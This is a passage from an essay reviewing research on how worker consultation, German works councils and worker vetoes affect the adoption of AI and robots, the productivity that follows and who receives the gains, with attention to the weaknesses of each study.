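The video about displacement made managers less willing to adopt AI or argue for it at work, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. That means about two in three of them scored below the average of managers who watched the neutral video. They also planned to employ fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations. They became more cautious about both AI and employing people, rather than planning to replace workers with software. The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers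 already thought well of AI.

Merritt and colleagues measured intentions straight after the video, and some managers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Still, their study is one of the few experiments on who holds back generative AI at work, and the managers who pulled back faced no works council or union demand. An employer that tries to move faster by refusing to consult workers may still be slowed by its own middle managers, particularly if it presents AI as a way to cut jobs.

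### Whether technology works better

In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Plants with works councils were no less likely to adopt robots, and those that did had about as many robots per worker as adopters without councils.

Plants with a council did tend to buy different robots. The share that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher than in plants without one. Fenced robots are generally larger and more productive than those designed to work beside people. This fits the theory that councils discourage so-so technology, but not the theory that they steer employers towards tools that assist workers, at least if assisting means working side by side.

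Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their workers. In the years before the plants adopted robots, that share was about 5 percentage points higher than in other plants. The gap rose to about 15 points around the time of adoption, then fell to 7. The productivity gap between the two groups also grew, from about 12 per cent before adoption to about 30 per cent afterwards.

Findeisen and colleagues present these plant comparisons as descriptive, since they cover fewer than 300 plants and a council may be a sign of good management. The productivity figures are also so imprecise that the gap may not have grown. Economists disagree about the general effect of German works councils. Research using the large German survey behind this study has mostly found that plants with councils are more productive, while research using European survey data has found the opposite for Germany.

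A 1991 Finnish law provides better evidence on cause. It gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils, mainly to improve communication with managers. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared how affected and unaffected firms changed after the law and found that it raised labour productivity but had no effect on how many people quit. The gain therefore probably didn't come from happier workers staying longer, and better information is a more likely explanation. Because the law let workers be heard without giving them a veto, this is some of the most relevant evidence on consultation, although it is more than 30 years old and has nothing to do with AI.

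Small experiments on asking workers for ideas have had mixed results. Wu and Paluck had some groups in a Chinese factory discuss problems and goals. Those groups' productivity rose by more than 10 per cent during the six weeks of discussions and stayed higher for another nine weeks, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The workers earned more when they produced more, so they had a reason to suggest improvements. In another experiment, few workers used a tool that let them give their employer feedback. The tool reduced absences but left productivity essentially unchanged.

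### Where the 16 per cent comes from

Dylan Nelson and Nathan Wilmers matched a survey of 30,000 American factories to records of pay and business performance. In the abstract of *Earnings Effects of Direct Worker Voice in Production* (2025), they report that factories using workers' input are more productive, but give no percentage. The widely repeated claim that listening to workers makes factories 16 per cent more productive comes from this research. The figure appears in Vereckey's MIT Sloan article, *For manufacturers, listening to workers pays off in productivity*, where it refers to revenue per worker.

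Vereckey writes that productivity "rose" at these employers, but Nelson and Wilmers compared different factories and did not follow what happened when managers at a factory began to listen to workers. Good managers may both listen to their staff and increase sales in other ways. Revenue per worker is also an imperfect measure of productivity, because a factory that buys expensive parts and bolts them together has high revenue per worker.

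The managers in the survey were also asking for ideas about production, which gives workers much less say than letting them decide whether to buy a machine. Wilmers told Vereckey that factory workers are fairly well protected from AI because they mostly work with their hands, so the figure is weak evidence about claims handlers.

Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, repeat the 16 per cent figure and propose an experiment with about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm, but have no results. They would randomly assign consultants to surveys run by people, weekly conversations with an AI agent, or no organised way of giving feedback, and follow their performance for three to six months. The experiment would test how well AI collects feedback, not whether consultants should have a say in how their firm uses AI.

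### Generative AI with and without representation

Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, found that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025. In the full report, Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB, 2026) treats this as a lower bound because employees can use AI without telling their employer. A works council or manager can slow the introduction of an official system, but has little control over employees who use chatbots on their phones.

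According to heise online, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that managers actively involved the works council in about 53 per cent of the companies studied, and that those companies had significantly fewer reports of AI making work more intense. Krzywdzinski accepts that talks with a council sometimes delay a new system, but thinks the time is well spent.

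The result is encouraging, but managers who involve the council may also choose gentler systems or give people more time to learn them, which could easily explain it. The researchers also interviewed managers and council chairs, who may not know how ordinary employees feel. An earlier report, Krzywdzinski's *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, gives a better idea of where the delays come from. In the half of workplaces where managers did not regularly involve the council, the two sides disagreed more over how long to test AI, whether to bring in outside experts, and how to handle data and monitor performance. Leaving the council out doesn't necessarily save time, because it can raise the same points later.

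A survey of works council members supports the same conclusion, but is weaker evidence. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) found that many members reported a lighter workload after AI was introduced, and that jobs had increased slightly overall after two years. Böckler Impuls (2026), a magazine from a foundation with close ties to German unions, took this as a sign that codetermination has a positive influence. But every workplace in the survey had a works council, so the survey can't show what would have happened without one.

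Evidence from the United States mostly concerns trust in management, because few workers there have representatives. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 employees. Those who said their employer had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Frequent users who trusted their leaders also reported productivity gains that were 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations larger, and they used AI more for learning and less for routine tasks. Frequent use without a clear strategy was associated with more burnout.

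These are employees' own impressions, and people who like their employer may rate everything about it more highly, including its AI. If trust improves how people use AI, consultation could help by building trust, but so might paying well and keeping promises. The Oxford Internet Institute's project on German works councils may eventually distinguish between these explanations. It will combine firms' records with new surveys to compare which kinds of AI firms adopt and how they use them, but it runs until September 2028.

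### Who receives the gains

Representation seems to affect who benefits from new technology more clearly than how fast it arrives. Findeisen and colleagues compared production workers at plants that installed their first robots with similar workers at plants that did not, then checked whether the difference was larger at plants with a works council. The effect of robots on workers' chances of keeping their jobs was about four percentage points more favourable at plants with a council than at plants without one. Councils also prevented pay cuts for workers in routine manual jobs, who earned about 3.5 per cent more than they otherwise would have. This part of the study has a stronger design than the plant comparisons, but the researchers could not assign councils to plants at random.

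Councils improved job security only where the plant could easily have found other workers. Where labour was scarce, employers kept their staff anyway. The benefit was greatest for workers aged 55 and over, who were more likely to stay unemployed if a robot displaced them.

Plants with councils hired significantly fewer new people around the time they adopted robots, although their total employment changed by about as much as at other plants that adopted robots. The councils thus protected the workers who elected them, but left fewer jobs for outsiders.

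The American factories that used workers' ideas paid 3.6 per cent more. Nelson and Wilmers attribute a third of this premium to higher productivity and the rest to greater bargaining power, since a worker whose ideas save money is harder to replace. Union members gained about twice as much. This may explain why some managers don't ask for ideas even when the ideas would pay for themselves.

### Consultation or a veto

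The case for consulting workers is fairly good. In Finland, Italy and Germany, laws that gave workers information and a chance to be heard did not reduce investment on average, and in some cases raised it or made firms more productive. None of these laws was about AI, but the reasons they might work apply at least as well to AI, which often fails because nobody asked the people who would use it. Consultation probably works better where workers can be candid because their jobs are safe, as at Kaiser Permanente. The Pakistani experiment suggests that employers can also encourage candour by giving workers a share of the gains.

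German codetermination gives workers more power than consultation does, and plants with works councils still adopted robots about as often as plants without them. But it does not give workers a veto, so these results support only a right to delay a system and negotiate over its use. We cannot infer from them what would happen if workers could refuse a system permanently.

The hold-up argument is stronger against that kind of power, especially if workers could withdraw their agreement after the employer had paid. Disputes can also be expensive, as the Hyundai strikes were, although those were mainly about pay.

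Even a good study could make a veto look better than it is. Suppose ten insurers want an AI system, and claims handlers at five of them refuse it. If the handlers mostly refuse bad systems, the five remaining systems will work well, and a researcher who looked only at those would conclude that a veto improves AI. She would also need to know how many of the refused systems would have been worth having. The comparison of German plants has a milder form of the same problem, because works councils did not seem to reduce the number of plants that adopted robots.

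An employer that cares only about productivity therefore has a decent reason to consult its workers early, but no comparable reason to give them a veto. Supporters of a veto have to base their case mainly on workers' freedom and their share of the gains. If they also want to limit the harm to investment, they could propose that the veto apply only once, before the employer signs a vendor contract, and that the agreed terms bind both sides afterwards.
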